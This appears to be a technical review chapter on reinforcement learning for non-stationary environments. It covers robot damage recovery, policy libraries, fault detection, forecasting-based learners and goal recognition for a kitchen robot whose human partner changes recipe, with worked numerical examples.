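MBCD selects a policy by comparing predictions. A robot can also select one by trying several and measuring how well they work. Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) did this with a real, damaged six-legged robot in *Robots that can adapt like animals*. Their method, Intelligent Trial and Error, does not diagnose the damage.

Before the robot is used, a computer simulates millions of gaits for its undamaged body and sorts them by the share of time each leg spends on the ground. With five possible values for each of six legs, there are 15,625 combinations. The computer keeps the fastest gait it finds for each combination. The resulting map holds about 13,000 gaits and their predicted speeds.

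When the robot's speed drops, it picks a promising gait from the map, walks with it for a few seconds and measures the speed. A statistical model then corrects the prediction for that gait and, to a lesser degree, for similar ones. If a gait that relies on the middle left leg fails, the predictions for other gaits that rely on that leg fall too. The robot weighs predicted speed against uncertainty when it chooses the next gait, so it doesn't waste trials on gaits similar to ones that failed. It stops when a measured speed exceeds 90 percent of the highest speed still predicted for any gait on the map.

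Cully and colleagues tested a robot with one leg shortened, unpowered or missing, and with two legs missing. A standard hand-designed gait moved the damaged robot at 0.03 to 0.05 metres per second. After the search, median speeds were 0.17 to 0.24 metres per second, compared with 0.32 for the undamaged robot using a gait from its map. The search took about 66 seconds and eight trials. The same search over the gait's 36 raw parameters, without the map, found nothing that worked.

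The map contains no damaged robots, but it works because it is varied enough to include gaits that hardly use the missing leg. The method doesn't remember what it finds, so it can't recognize a condition that returns, as Vicco Zarate and Vicco (2026) point out in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting with Physics-Indexed Specialist Memory*.

Bayesian policy reuse adds recognition to trial and error. Rosman, Hawasly and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Bayesian Policy Reuse*, designed it for short encounters, such as a museum display that must adjust to each visitor before the visitor walks away. In advance, the system runs every policy in its library on every known type of task and records the results. In use, it keeps a belief, a probability for each type. It picks a policy, runs it for a whole episode and observes a signal, such as the total reward. Then it updates the belief:

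new probability of a type ∝ old probability × probability of the signal under that type and policy

Suppose a robot has a fast gait that earns a reward of 10 on dry floors and 2 on ice, and a careful gait that earns 7 on both. If dry and icy floors are equally likely, the fast gait earns 6 on average, so the careful gait looks better. But the careful gait earns the same on both floors, so using it doesn't help the robot learn which floor it is on. A robot that always chose the gait with the higher expected reward would therefore use the careful gait forever. One trial of the fast gait is usually enough to identify the floor. If rewards vary with a standard deviation of 2, a reward of 3 raises the probability of ice from 50 to 99.8 percent. Compared with the careful gait, the trial loses 5 on ice, while on a dry floor the fast gait gains 3 in every episode. The trial is therefore worthwhile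 on average if at least two episodes remain, including the trial itself.

Calculating the best sequence of trials is usually intractable when there are many policies and types. Rosman and colleagues instead use rules that score each policy on both its expected reward and how much the system could learn by running it.

### A library that evolution fills

The Evolutionary Neuroplastic Agent (ENA), which Vicco Zarate and Vicco published in November 2026, combines a detector like MBCD's with Bayesian policy reuse. It keeps a population of small neural networks and improves them by random mutation and selection. When a network does well, ENA stores a frozen copy of it under the currently detected situation. After training, the library of copies stays fixed, and ENA only chooses which one to use.

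ENA was tested on CartPole, in which a cart has to keep a pole upright for 500 steps. The agent trained in turn under three combinations of gravity and pole, named after Mars, Jupiter and Earth. It then faced five unannounced situations, two of them new, and succeeded in 83.2 percent of test episodes, averaged over 30 runs. With the library, the detector and the extra search after failures all removed, it succeeded in 38.5 percent. With only the library restored, it succeeded in 24.7 percent. Detection also enlarged the library and reset some of the agent's statistics, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from sorting policies by situation.

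The rule for choosing among stored policies mattered as much as the detector. When ENA used the top-ranked policy for the situation it had detected, success fell from 83.2 to 59.2 percent, no better than a version without a library. A stored policy can fail even in the situation it was stored for, perhaps because it qualified by luck. Bayesian policy reuse abandons such a policy after a few poor episodes. MBCD has no such check, though it continues to train the policy it selects.

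With equal practice, ENA was also more reliable on CartPole than three standard learners, including SAC and the widely used PPO (proximal policy optimization). The difference came mainly from the Jupiter version, where PPO's return fell from 498 at the end of training to 22 after it had moved on to Earth. But PPO learned faster, and first solved the Mars version after a median of 10,018 steps, compared with 44,841 for ENA, which spent about 85 percent of its steps evaluating candidate networks.

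On a version of Half-Cheetah that rewards running as fast as possible, ENA did worse than SAC in four of five situations. The table gives average returns after training.

| Situation | ENA | PPO | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth gravity, light headwind (trained first) | 2,000 | 2,208 | 4,353 |
| Strong gravity, rough ground (trained second) | 2,417 | 1,302 | 1,301 |
| Mars gravity, slippery ground (trained last) | 1,773 | 2,506 | 10,146 |
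| Icy floor (never trained) | 1,915 | 2,203 | 6,774 |
| Strong headwind (never trained) | 996 | 929 | 2,642 |

ENA forgot nothing, while SAC kept only about a third of its earlier return on the first two situations. On Earth, however, SAC's partly forgotten policy earned more than twice as much as ENA's. A library can only preserve what the learner achieved. Vicco Zarate and Vicco propose keeping ENA's detection and selection but training each situation's policy with a method such as SAC. That would be similar to MBCD, which they did not compare with their system.

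### Changes that leave no trace

All of these detectors work only if a change affects the data. If the robot never uses a weakened motor, the divergence between old and new data is zero and the CUSUM delay is infinite, whatever the threshold. *BAPR* (Zhang, Zheng and Zhang, 2026) proves a more general result for motor faults. If two situations turn a policy's commands into identical motor signals in every state it can reach, no method can tell them apart better than chance.

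They also prove that mistaking one fault for another causes an immediate error proportional to how strongly the policy drives the affected motors. A fault in an idle motor therefore does no harm until the task changes, and it will have gone undetected until then.

The remedy is to act in order to find out. *Diagnose, Recover, Certify* gives a robot a small budget of test movements, each of which exercises one motor, to spend before it receives its next task. For each test, the method calculates two responses in advance: that of a healthy robot and that of a robot with a typical fault. Let r be the observed response minus the healthy one, and h the faulty response minus the healthy one. The score

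score = (r · h) / |h|

measures how far the deviation points in the direction the fault would cause. The scores update a probability for each possible fault location, and the method next runs the test that promises the largest reduction in risk for its cost.

It then compensates by scaling the motor's command. A motor at 35 percent strength needs a command about 2.9 times as large, up to the motor's limit. When the motor's remaining strength G is uncertain, the best factor is the average of G divided by the average of G². That factor is only 1.2 for a motor that is equally likely to be healthy or at 35 percent. Finally, the method estimates a minimum return for each possible task and uses a safe fallback policy if that minimum is too low.

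The results depend heavily on the robot. The method detected 75 percent of hidden faults on Half-Cheetah, compared with 8.5 percent for randomly chosen tests. On two simple robots, Hopper and Swimmer, it detected nearly all of them. On the Humanoid, which has far more joints to check, it detected 16.5 percent, less than the 24 percent detected by a simpler method that chose tests by expected risk. When limited to two tests, it detected about 20 percent on average across the robots in that comparison. The method assumes that at most one motor has failed and that the failure is a loss of strength.

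ENA needed tests even to detect changes that affected its data. On Half-Cheetah, its usual detector learned a simple linear model of the robot's movements for each situation. In a benchmark with three situations and two changes, it reported 26 changes on average and created about 22 situations. Vicco Zarate and Vicco did not isolate the cause, but they suspect that linear models describe a running body poorly and that a change of gait can look like a change in the world. MBCD, which uses larger networks, did not have this problem on its own version of the robot, so passive detection seems to depend on good models.

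Vicco Zarate and Vicco made the robot perform the same 64-step sequence of torques after every episode and compared the responses. Since the actions never vary, any difference must come from the world or from chance. This detector met the benchmark's targets in 29 of 30 runs, and the test is 6.4 percent as long as an episode. But it requires resetting the robot to a standard starting position each time, which is easy in a simulator but awkward for a delivery robot on a pavement. They suggest adding a small test signal to the robot's normal actions instead, but haven't tried it.

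### New situations and the size of the library

A system that always picks the best-fitting model can't detect a new situation, because some model always fits best. *Detecting Changes and Avoiding Catastrophic Forgetting in Dynamic Partially Observable Environments* (2020) replaces the ranking with a statistical test that can reject every stored model. The test counts how often each observation followed each kind of prediction and compares those counts with the ones each model implies. If the recent data are too improbable under all the models, the system starts a new one. With 20 recent observations, the test sometimes confused two similar environments. Using more observations made it steadier but slower.

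A vague model can pass this test indefinitely. Suppose observations follow the pattern 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, and a model gives 0 and 1 equal chances at every step. The test accepts the model because its overall frequencies are right, although a better model would predict every observation. MBCD probably has a similar weakness, since it measures errors in units of the current model's own uncertainty, so even large errors count for little when that model is very uncertain.

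Measures based on the library can't reveal a new situation either. Rosman and colleagues score their method by "library regret", the shortfall from the best policy in the library. The best stored policy therefore has zero library regret even if every policy in the library is useless. The stopping rule of Intelligent Trial and Error has the same problem, because each failed trial can lower the best remaining prediction, which lowers the standard a gait must meet.

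In ENA's tests, the results depended on how much the new situation differed from the old ones. When CartPole had slightly more than Earth's gravity, the detector matched it to the Earth situation in all 30 runs, and the Earth policies balanced the pole for an average of 490 of 500 steps. At about five times Earth's gravity, the detector correctly found no match, but average balancing time fell to 367 steps. The detector also reported about 16 changes per run when there was at most one, and each report reset the belief. On Half-Cheetah, it classified the strong headwind as Earth in all 20 runs, although ENA's return there was half as high. Part of that drop was unavoidable, since SAC's return also fell, but the detector did not signal a problem.

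Creating models too readily also causes problems. Every duplicate divides the training data further, needs its own warm-up and adds to the computation at every step. MBCD sets no limit on the number of models. Rosman and colleagues suggest merging two tasks into one type if no policy in the library earns noticeably different rewards on them. Unlike a comparison of predictions, this test measures the differences that matter for reward, but it requires running every policy on both tasks.

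When situations differ in a simple, known way, one policy may be enough. Zhang and colleagues studied a version of Half-Cheetah in which faults reverse the direction of three of the six motors. Their system infers from the robot's movements which motors are reversed, typically within three steps, and flips the commands to those motors to compensate. Across five trained policies, it scored 4,076, against 3,246 for a library with a separate policy for each fault. Policies trained separately can develop incompatible gaits, so switching between them in mid-stride may disturb the robot more than the fault did. In a later test with ten new policies, the system averaged 3,297, against 2,287 for soft actor-critic (SAC), but it beat SAC in only seven of the ten pairings, short of the eight the researchers had set as their standard beforehand. The approach requires a complete list of possible faults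 and a known correction for each.

None of these designs handles gradual change well, because there is no change point at which to create a new model. A model that learns fast enough to follow the drift loses its record of the original situation. A slower one falls behind until it fails the test, and the library fills up with models of situations that never recur.

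## A learner that forecasts the next situation

A model library copes badly with gradual change, but if the change is steady, a learner can extrapolate it.

A learner that only reacts to change always lags behind it, because it chooses its next policy from past data. Averaging that data increases the lag. If the household's ideal grocery order shifts by the same amount every week, the robot's average of the last nine orders is five weeks out of date. A shorter sliding window or heavier discounting reduces the lag, but not below one week, because the latest order is already a week old.

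Forecasting can remove the lag if the change follows a pattern. Padakandla gives the example of a traffic signal that sets how long each lane's light stays green, where traffic varies with the time of day and special events. The signal can lengthen the green light before the morning rush because the rush comes every weekday. It can't forecast the crowd at a one-off concert from past traffic, so someone has to tell it about the concert.

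### From past rewards to a forecast

*Optimizing for the Future in Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues, 2020) presents Prognosticator, a learner that searches for the policy with the highest forecast reward. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical description of states, actions and rewards.) Prognosticator estimates what a candidate policy would have earned in each past episode, fits a curve to those estimates and extends the curve to forecast the policy's future reward. It does this without modeling the world or how it changes.

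The estimates are needed because each episode happened only once, under the policy in use at the time. Prognosticator reweights the recorded rewards by how much more or less likely the candidate was to take the recorded actions:

estimate for an episode = sum over steps t of γ^t × reward(t) × (product over steps up to t of π(a | s) / β(a | s))

Here π(a | s) is the candidate's probability of taking the recorded action, β(a | s) is the old policy's probability of taking it, and γ is a number just below 1 that gives later rewards slightly less weight.

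Suppose the grocery robot used to take the bridge 80 percent of the time, earning 5, and the park 20 percent of the time, earning 7. A candidate policy takes the park 60 percent of the time and the bridge 40 percent, so its true average is 6.2. The estimate from a park trip is 7 × 0.6/0.2 = 21, and the estimate from a bridge trip is 5 × 0.4/0.8 = 2.5. Both are far from 6.2, but their average, weighted by how often the robot took each route, is 0.2 × 21 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 6.2. The method is therefore correct on average, although its estimate from any one episode can be badly wrong.

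Now suppose the learner has such estimates for two policies over four episodes and fits a straight line to each series by least squares.

| | Episode 1 | Episode 2 | Episode 3 | Episode 4 | Average | Forecast for episode 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 8.5 | 6 |
| Policy B | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 5.5 | 8 |
| Weight in the forecast | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | | |

A is better on average, but the trends favour B. The last row shows how the forecast is calculated. For a straight line through four episodes, the forecast is a weighted sum of the four estimates, with weights that depend only on the episode numbers. For A, the sum is −5 + 0 + 4 + 7 = 6.

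The negative weight matters because only a method that counts old successes against a policy can prefer B. A did at least as well as B in every episode, so any method that averages past rewards with positive weights ranks A at least as high, however strongly it favours recent data. A method that uses only the last episode ranks them equally.

Prognosticator adjusts the parameters of a single policy rather than choosing from a list. It calculates how a small change in the parameters would alter each past estimate, multiplies each effect by that estimate's weight in the forecast, and adds up the results. It then moves the parameters in the direction that raises the forecast, even if the new policy would have done worse in some old episodes.

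If the learner updates its policy only every few episodes, it can maximize the average forecast over the episodes until the next update. Over the next three episodes, A is forecast to average 5 and B to average 9. Prognosticator also adds a bonus for keeping its choices partly random. This randomness forces exploration and keeps the divisor β away from zero, which makes future reweighting less noisy.

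### Results on three simulated problems

Chandak and colleagues tested two versions of Prognosticator. The plain version treats all past episodes equally when it fits the curve. The weighted version gives more weight to episodes that the candidate policy was likely to produce, which introduces some bias but reduces noise. Both versions fit a sum of cosine waves. In a test on one problem, a straight line did poorly, while cosine waves and polynomials worked well.

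They compared these with two learners that don't forecast. One updates its policy using only the latest episodes, and the other uses all past episodes equally. The three simulated problems were:

- a recommender with five items, whose appeal to the user rises and falls in seasonal cycles
- an agent that has up to 15 moves to reach a slowly moving goal
- a patient with type 1 diabetes, whose response to insulin swings between two known settings while the learner tunes the two numbers that determine the dose before each meal

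When nothing changed, all the methods did about equally well on the recommender, though the learner that used all past data did slightly better. As change sped up, the regret of both learners without forecasts rose quickly. On the recommender and the moving goal, both versions of Prognosticator did better than those two learners. On the diabetes problem, the weighted version did best, while the plain version did no better than the learner that used all past data. Insulin doses vary continuously, which makes reweighting much noisier.

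These results probably overstate how well the method would work in practice. Chandak and colleagues tried 2,000 combinations of settings for each method on each problem and reported the best one. A system in use can't replay its future to find good settings, and they note that Prognosticator is particularly sensitive to the size of the bonus for randomness. All three problems also change smoothly, which suits a sum of waves.

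### Learning how situations follow one another

A learner can forecast the situation rather than the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning amidst Lifelong Non-Stationarity* (Xie, Harrison and Finn, 2020) presents a method that does this, called LILAC (Lifelong Latent Actor-Critic). LILAC assumes that a hidden set of numbers, z, describes the situation in each episode, and that each z depends on the one before.

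LILAC learns z from experience. One network estimates z from a finished episode. Another must predict the robot's movements and rewards from z, so z has to capture whatever differs between episodes. A third network, with an internal memory, learns to predict the next z from earlier ones, and the policy receives this prediction as an extra input. When the world changes, LILAC can keep the same policy and give it a new z, as long as the new situation resembles earlier ones, whereas Prognosticator has to change its policy.

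In one test, a simulated robot arm had to reach an invisible target that moved 0.5 radians around a circle of radius 0.1 after each episode. An arm that always reached for the target's last position would miss by about 0.05. One that reached for the center of the circle as a compromise would miss by 0.1. An arm that had learned the rotation could reach for the right place from the start. Xie and colleagues also tested changes in the wind and target speed for Half-Cheetah, the payload of a walking robot, and the forces on an agent collecting food in an open world.

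LILAC earned higher and steadier rewards than three other learners in all four tests. SAC and PPO, the standard learners from the robot comparisons, settled into average behaviour. The third learner, SLAC, estimates the hidden situation within each episode but doesn't model how episodes follow one another, and its rewards rose and fell as the tasks cycled. When the target's speed varied from 0.2 to 0.8 radians per episode, LILAC's performance hardly changed. With a fixed target, it matched SAC. Each result comes from only three training runs, and LILAC and Prognosticator were not compared with each other.

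LILAC assumes that the situation changes only between episodes. It also keeps its forecast for a whole episode, even if the first few steps show that the forecast was wrong.

A third option is to forecast the world's rules and train a policy under the forecast rules, as in *Tempo Adaptation in Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2023). This lets the learner use any standard training method, but it requires a measurable quantity that fully describes the change. Road temperature might serve for a robot that has to cope with ice, but no such quantity exists for a customer's taste.

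### Forecasting in 2025 and 2026

Recent methods relax some of these assumptions. *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (Ada, Martius and colleagues, 2025) combines a forecast with evidence from the current episode. The sensors in its setting have an unknown error that stays constant during an episode and changes between episodes. For example, a delivery robot's position sensor might read four metres too far north all one day and two metres too far south all the next.

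Their method, FORL, gives the past errors to a ready-made forecasting model, which predicts the next ones without further training. At the start of an episode, the robot has only this forecast to correct its readings. After a few steps, it can also use its recent movements. A constant error cancels out when the robot subtracts one reading from the next, so it can calculate how far it has moved without knowing where it is. If it moves three steps north and hits a wall, it must have started three steps south of a wall. A second model generates positions that fit the recent movements, and FORL looks for the closest match between these and the forecast.

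FORL did better than the methods it was compared with on standard simulated tasks, with sensor errors taken from real-world time series. Ada and colleagues point out that correcting the readings by forecast alone works only as well as the forecaster does. FORL handles only errors that add a constant to the readings, and the robot must eventually learn the true errors of past episodes to forecast new ones.

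Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) address changes that come at irregular intervals, including within an episode, in *Wavelet Predictive Representations for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that models like LILAC's, in which each situation depends only on the one before, work for smooth change but accumulate errors when change is rapid. Their method, WISDOM, applies a wavelet transform to its sequence of situation estimates. The simplest such transform replaces each pair of neighbouring values with their average and their difference, up to a constant factor. The averages show the slow trend, and the differences show rapid changes. Repeating the step on the averages reveals slower and slower trends. WISDOM learned faster and reached higher rewards than earlier methods on simulated robot tasks and a diabetes simulator.

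Two 2026 papers apply forecasting to safety. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) compares how much a learner will have to adapt to a forecast change with how much it can adapt in time. Suppose a hard frost is due in two days and the grocery robot needs a week to relearn how to brake. The system should treat steep streets as unsafe for this robot and restrict its routes before the frost arrives, even though a robot that learned faster could use those streets safely. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives the safety limits themselves from a forecast of the hidden situation.

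It seems safer to use forecasts to tighten limits than to loosen them. If the frost doesn't come, the robot has taken a few unnecessary detours. But a robot that raises its speed limit because of a forecast thaw may hit someone if the ground is still icy.

### Preferences that depend on what just happened

In the models above, the world changes on its own, but a person's preferences can also change in response to events. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022), a doctoral thesis on robots that learn from human choices, models a passenger who switches between modes, such as patient and hurried, each with its own reward function. For example, a usually calm passenger stuck behind a slow car may start to care more about speed and less about keeping a distance.

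The probability of the next mode depends on the current mode m and on what the passenger has just experienced:

probability of moving to mode m′ ∝ G(m, m′) × exp(u(m′, recent drive))

G describes which switches are possible or likely in general, and u scores how well mode m′ would have suited the recent drive. Suppose there are two modes with equal values in G. If both would have suited the recent drive equally well, each has a 50 percent chance. If another car cuts in and the hurried mode scores 1 point higher than the other, the hurried mode's probability rises to 73 percent.

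Standard preference learning asks a person to choose between two short clips. If the person is patient in one question and hurried in the next, it treats the inconsistency as noise. Bıyık's method instead asks questions in linked sequences. The passenger watches an opening clip that sets the mood, chooses between two continuations, and then chooses between two continuations of the clip they picked. From these choices, the method can learn both the reward function for each mode and how events cause switches between modes.

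When simulated passengers switched modes as the model assumes, the method recovered both reward functions, even from noisy answers. It learned the more common mode faster and took longer to learn the rules for switching.

The evidence from real people was weaker. Ten participants answered such questions about simulated driving. They gave the highest ratings to drives based on the learned reward functions, so the method had learned something about their preferences. But each person's two learned modes differed by only 6 to 12 percent in average reward, and the ratings did not clearly depend on mode. Bıyık calls the study inconclusive on whether people switch modes at all. He suggests that legal driving leaves little room for differences and that a simulation may not provoke real frustration.

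The recent drive includes the robot's own actions, so in this model the robot can cause the change it is trying to predict. Prognosticator's assumptions rule this out.

### When the pattern breaks

A forecast can't predict a change without precedent, and it can remain wrong afterwards. Say a policy earns 8 per trip until roadworks begin, and 2 on every trip after that. After three trips with roadworks, its last four rewards are 8, 2, 2 and 2. The straight-line forecast for the next trip is −4 + 0 + 1 + 2 = −1, because fitting a line turns a single drop into a continuing decline. The plain average, 3.5, is also wrong, but by only half as much. Chandak and colleagues assume that no policy's reward jumps abruptly, and suggest adding a method that detects such jumps. In this example, a detector that discarded the 8 would leave three rewards of 2, and the forecast would be correct.

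Even a smooth trend can reverse. If A and B keep to their trends, choosing B in episode 5 earns 2 points more than choosing A. If both trends reverse then, A returns to 8 and B to 6, so choosing B earns 2 points less. With these numbers, following the forecast earns more on average only if the trends are more likely to continue than to reverse.

Noise is a problem even when the trend is real. If the errors in the estimates are independent and equally large, the straight-line forecast from four episodes has six times the variance of their average. If each estimate has a standard deviation of 2 and the errors for A and B are unrelated, the forecast would wrongly favour A 28 percent of the time, while the average would do so 98 percent of the time. The forecast is still much better, despite its higher variance.

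But if there is no trend and A is simply better by 1 point, the forecast would choose B 39 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for the average. When data are scarce, a forecast that is right on average can still choose the worse policy more often. Chandak and colleagues are therefore too generous to their method in such cases when they say there is little reason not to use it if the world might be changing. Their argument is that its plain version is right on average even when nothing changes. More data shrink both errors, but a straight-line forecast still has about four times the variance of an average over the same episodes.

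Run and Ding, writing about models that adapt through their context window, recommend tests that vary how often changes occur and how visible they are. Tests of forecasting methods should also vary how predictable the changes are. The experiments with Prognosticator and LILAC varied the speed of change but kept the pattern regular, so they don't measure how much reward a learner loses when it keeps forecasting from a pattern that has ended.

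## A kitchen robot whose partner changes recipe

A cook may start a smoothie and decide halfway through to make a parfait instead. A robot helper can't predict this change by extrapolating a trend, so if the cook doesn't mention the new plan, the robot has to infer it from what the cook does next. Researchers call this task goal recognition.

*I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a kitchen robot designed to work with a partner who changes recipe. The robot doesn't rely on being told, because people can't always say what they are doing. The paper gives the example of a mason on a noisy building site who has to move indoors when it rains. A robot helping the mason can learn of the change only by seeing the mason reach for drywall screws instead of bricks. The water and buckets it has already brought are still useful for cleaning, but more mortar would be wasted.

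### Why ordinary inference lags

The standard approach is Bayesian and works like the belief update in Bayesian policy reuse. The robot keeps a probability for each goal. Each time its partner acts, it multiplies that probability by how likely the action would be if the partner had that goal.

Suppose a cook is making either a smoothie or a parfait, and the robot starts with even odds. If each of the cook's first five actions is four times as likely for a smoothie, the odds reach 4⁵, or about 1,000 to 1, in favour of the smoothie. If the cook then switches, and each new action is four times as likely for a parfait, the odds take five more actions to return to even. After ten smoothie actions, they would take ten. Until then, the robot still considers the smoothie more likely and helps with the wrong dish.

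The delay comes from the assumption that the goal never changes, which makes every old action count as evidence about the current goal. In a CUSUM detector, the floor at zero prevents a similar build-up. A Bayesian filter can prevent it by allowing for a switch before each action. With a 5 percent chance of a switch, the update starts with

P(smoothie) ← 0.95 × P(smoothie) + 0.05 × P(parfait)

Even if the robot was certain that the cook was making the smoothie, the odds before the next action are now at most 0.95 to 0.05, or 19 to 1. The table shows the odds of smoothie to parfait after the cook switches. Both columns start from even odds, followed by the same five smoothie actions. The odds in the second column still reach 54 to 1 because the cap applies before each action, and the last smoothie action then raises them.

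| Actions since the switch | Goal assumed fixed | 5% chance of a switch at each step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 to 1 | 54 to 1 |
| 1 | 256 to 1 | 3.5 to 1 |
| 2 | 64 to 1 | 1 to 1.3 |
| 3 | 16 to 1 | 1 to 5 |
| 5 | even | 1 to 35 |

The robot now detects the change after two actions instead of five, but it is easier to mislead. If the partner makes one mistake that is 20 times as likely when making a parfait as when making a smoothie, the robot switches to favouring the parfait, whereas the filter with a fixed goal would still favour the smoothie by 50 to 1.

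Jain and Argall (2018), in *Recursive Bayesian Human Intent Recognition in Shared-Control Robotics*, used a filter of this kind for a robot arm that people steer with a joystick. The filter assumed a 10 percent chance of a switch at each step, split equally among the other goals. Twelve novices steered the arm towards objects and sometimes changed target on the way. An older method that didn't account for switches offered help soonest, but it was often confidently wrong after a change of target. In trials with such a change, the filter did significantly better on a score that penalizes confident mistakes. It was also right more of the time, but that difference was not significant.

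The remedy works less well when there are many goals, because they share the switch probability. With 30 recipes, each of the other 29 gets about a third of a percent, so the odds against the new recipe can still reach about 260 to 1. If each action favors the new recipe by 4 to 1, the cook would need about four actions to bring the odds back to even.

A filter that allows for recipe switches discounts all old evidence equally. Methods that infer intent from short windows of recent behaviour, such as the one in *Inferring Non-Stationary Human Preferences for Human-Agent Teams*, have the same drawback. In a kitchen, some old actions still matter after a switch. Chopped vegetables can go into a stew as well as a salad, and the robot shouldn't fetch what is already on the counter.

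### Which past actions still count

The robot designed by Ghose and colleagues starts with two stores of knowledge. The goal bank lists every recipe the cook might make. The policy bank holds many of the action sequences that lead to each recipe, because a cook can usually add ingredients in several orders. It resembles the model libraries of the simulated robots, except that it describes what the person might do rather than what the robot should do. From the two banks, the robot can look up which actions serve which recipes. This is an invented example with four recipes:

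| Action | Berry smoothie | Fruit parfait | Fruit oatmeal | Chocolate parfait | Recipes served |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get berries | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Get yogurt | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Get sugar | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Get oats | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Pour yogurt into a glass | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Switch on the blender | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Get chocolate chips | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

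Suppose the cook gets berries and switches on the blender. Only the smoothie recipe uses both. Then the cook pours yogurt into a glass. No recipe in the bank combines all three actions, so the robot infers that the cook has changed recipes.

Under the general rule, the robot tracks up to three subsets of the cook's past actions, each a guess about which actions belong to the current recipe. It adds each new action to every subset, then checks whether any recipe in the policy bank could have produced the actions in each subset, in any order. If at least one subset still fits a recipe, the robot assumes the goal hasn't changed; otherwise it infers a switch.

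Under this rule, one incompatible action is enough to detect a change of recipe, however long the cook worked on the old one, because the rule doesn't accumulate odds in favor of the old recipe. But it treats evidence as all or nothing, so it can't distinguish a change of mind from a slip or from a way of cooking the dish that is missing from the bank.

After a switch, the robot has to decide which earlier actions to keep. Checking every subset is impractical, because 14 past actions have 16,384 subsets. Instead, the robot ranks the actions by how common they are across the recipes in the bank and drops the least common first. In the example, it drops the blender before the berries. It combines the remaining actions with the latest one and keeps the combinations that fit a recipe. Yogurt in a glass fits both parfaits, but with the berries added, it fits only the fruit parfait. The robot keeps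 both subsets, because the berries could be meant for the new dish or left over from the old one.

This procedure favours new recipes that reuse the cook's earlier work. A real cook with berries already on the counter might plausibly choose such a recipe, but this preference did not help the robot in the experiments. Each recipe was followed equally often by every other, so earlier actions were no use for predicting the next recipe.

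### Actions that lead the cook to reveal the goal

A robot that only watches has to wait until the cook happens to do something informative. Ghose and colleagues' robot tries to make that happen sooner. For each subset, it adds up the table's columns for all the recipes that still fit, and it prioritizes actions with high totals. In the example, getting oats and getting sugar each score 1 for the first subset and 2 for the second, for a total of 3. Getting chocolate chips scores 1, and the blender scores 0.

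The robot therefore fetches the oats and sugar, which are useful for either parfait. Neither partner can repeat an action already taken, so the cook is soon left with the steps on which the two parfaits differ. When the cook reaches for the chocolate chips, the robot can tell which parfait they want. Ghose and colleagues use the term "Differentiating Actions" for such steps, which serve at least one of the remaining recipes but only a few.

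To choose a move, the robot looks three moves ahead in a tree of possible futures, with one tree for each subset. At each point it considers only the five actions that most often follow the previous one, which limits the search to 3 × 5³ = 375 branches. A branch's score counts only the robot's moves, because counting the cook's would favour futures in which the cook takes general actions, which reveal little. If the same branch appears in several trees, the robot adds its scores. It then takes the first step of the best branch, waits for the cook's response and plans again. Computing each action takes 2 to 5 seconds on a powerful graphics card.

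Scoring actions across several possible recipes also avoids a weakness that Pellegrinelli, Admoni and colleagues (2016) found in earlier systems. Those systems predicted a single goal and then acted on it, so they adapted poorly when the goal changed.

The score contains no measure of information, so the cook reveals the recipe only as a side effect of the robot using up the general actions. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) adds such a measure, in a setting where the person's goal stays fixed. It defines a critical decision point as a state in which different goals call for different next actions, and the robot tries to steer the person to such a state while still helping.

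In simulated cooking, where a recipe took 18.7 steps on average, the robot and its partner needed 0.70 extra steps. A method that chose actions mainly to gain information needed 7.02, because it committed too early to specific actions that often didn't help. A method that acted on its current best guess, without trying to draw out the cook's goal, needed 11.0. A version of the robot that favoured only general actions predicted recipes well but put off the specific work, which added unnecessary steps.

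The same idea works against an opponent who wants to hide the goal. In a game of hide-and-seek, the seeker robot lets the hider see it, so the hider flees towards a junction. The seeker then moves out of view and watches which way the hider goes. In tests with real robots, a researcher steered the hider using one of the strategies that the seeker already knew. The seeker caught the hider in 27 time steps on average, 24 fewer than a seeker that only chased and 39 fewer than one that explored at random.

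### What the experiments found

The main test of the 2025 robot used 30 recipes for pasta, stew, salad, oatmeal, smoothies and parfaits. A simulated cook started one recipe and then changed to another. The cook always moved first, and then the cook and robot alternated. Ghose and colleagues ran each of the 870 ordered pairs of recipes three times. A run without mistakes took 28.7 steps on average.

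Three kinds of simulated cook took part:

- one that kept to a single recipe
- one that switched at a random point but otherwise cooked perfectly
- one that also made a mistake with a probability of 10 percent at each step

At that rate, a cook who takes 14 of the roughly 28 steps makes at least one mistake in 77 percent of sessions. The researchers let each switching cook change recipe only once, to keep the trials comparable.

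Listing every possible order of steps was impractical, so the researchers trained a classifier to estimate the probability of each recipe from the actions so far. It learned from 300,000 sampled sequences and identified the right recipe for 86.8 percent of the sequences held back for testing.

The main competitor was Jain and Argall's filter, adapted from joystick control to cooking. Two other methods, one that seeks critical decision points and one that maximizes information, assume a fixed goal. Comparing against them showed how much a system loses by ignoring goal changes.

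When the cook kept to one recipe, the new method and the filter both made their last wrong guess around the middle of the session. When the cook switched, the new method identified the new recipe sooner than the filter and made its last wrong guess before all three competitors. It also needed the fewest extra steps with every kind of cook. Ghose and colleagues plot these differences but don't list the numbers.

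The comparison favours the new method in two ways. The simulated cooks follow the same recipes that are stored in the robot's banks, so the robot never encounters an unfamiliar way of making a dish. The filter was designed for an arm and a few nearby objects, and at each step it relies mainly on the cook's latest action, which is a poor guide when 30 recipes share many steps. The results show that keeping selected older actions and acting to draw out the goal help together, but not how much each contributes.

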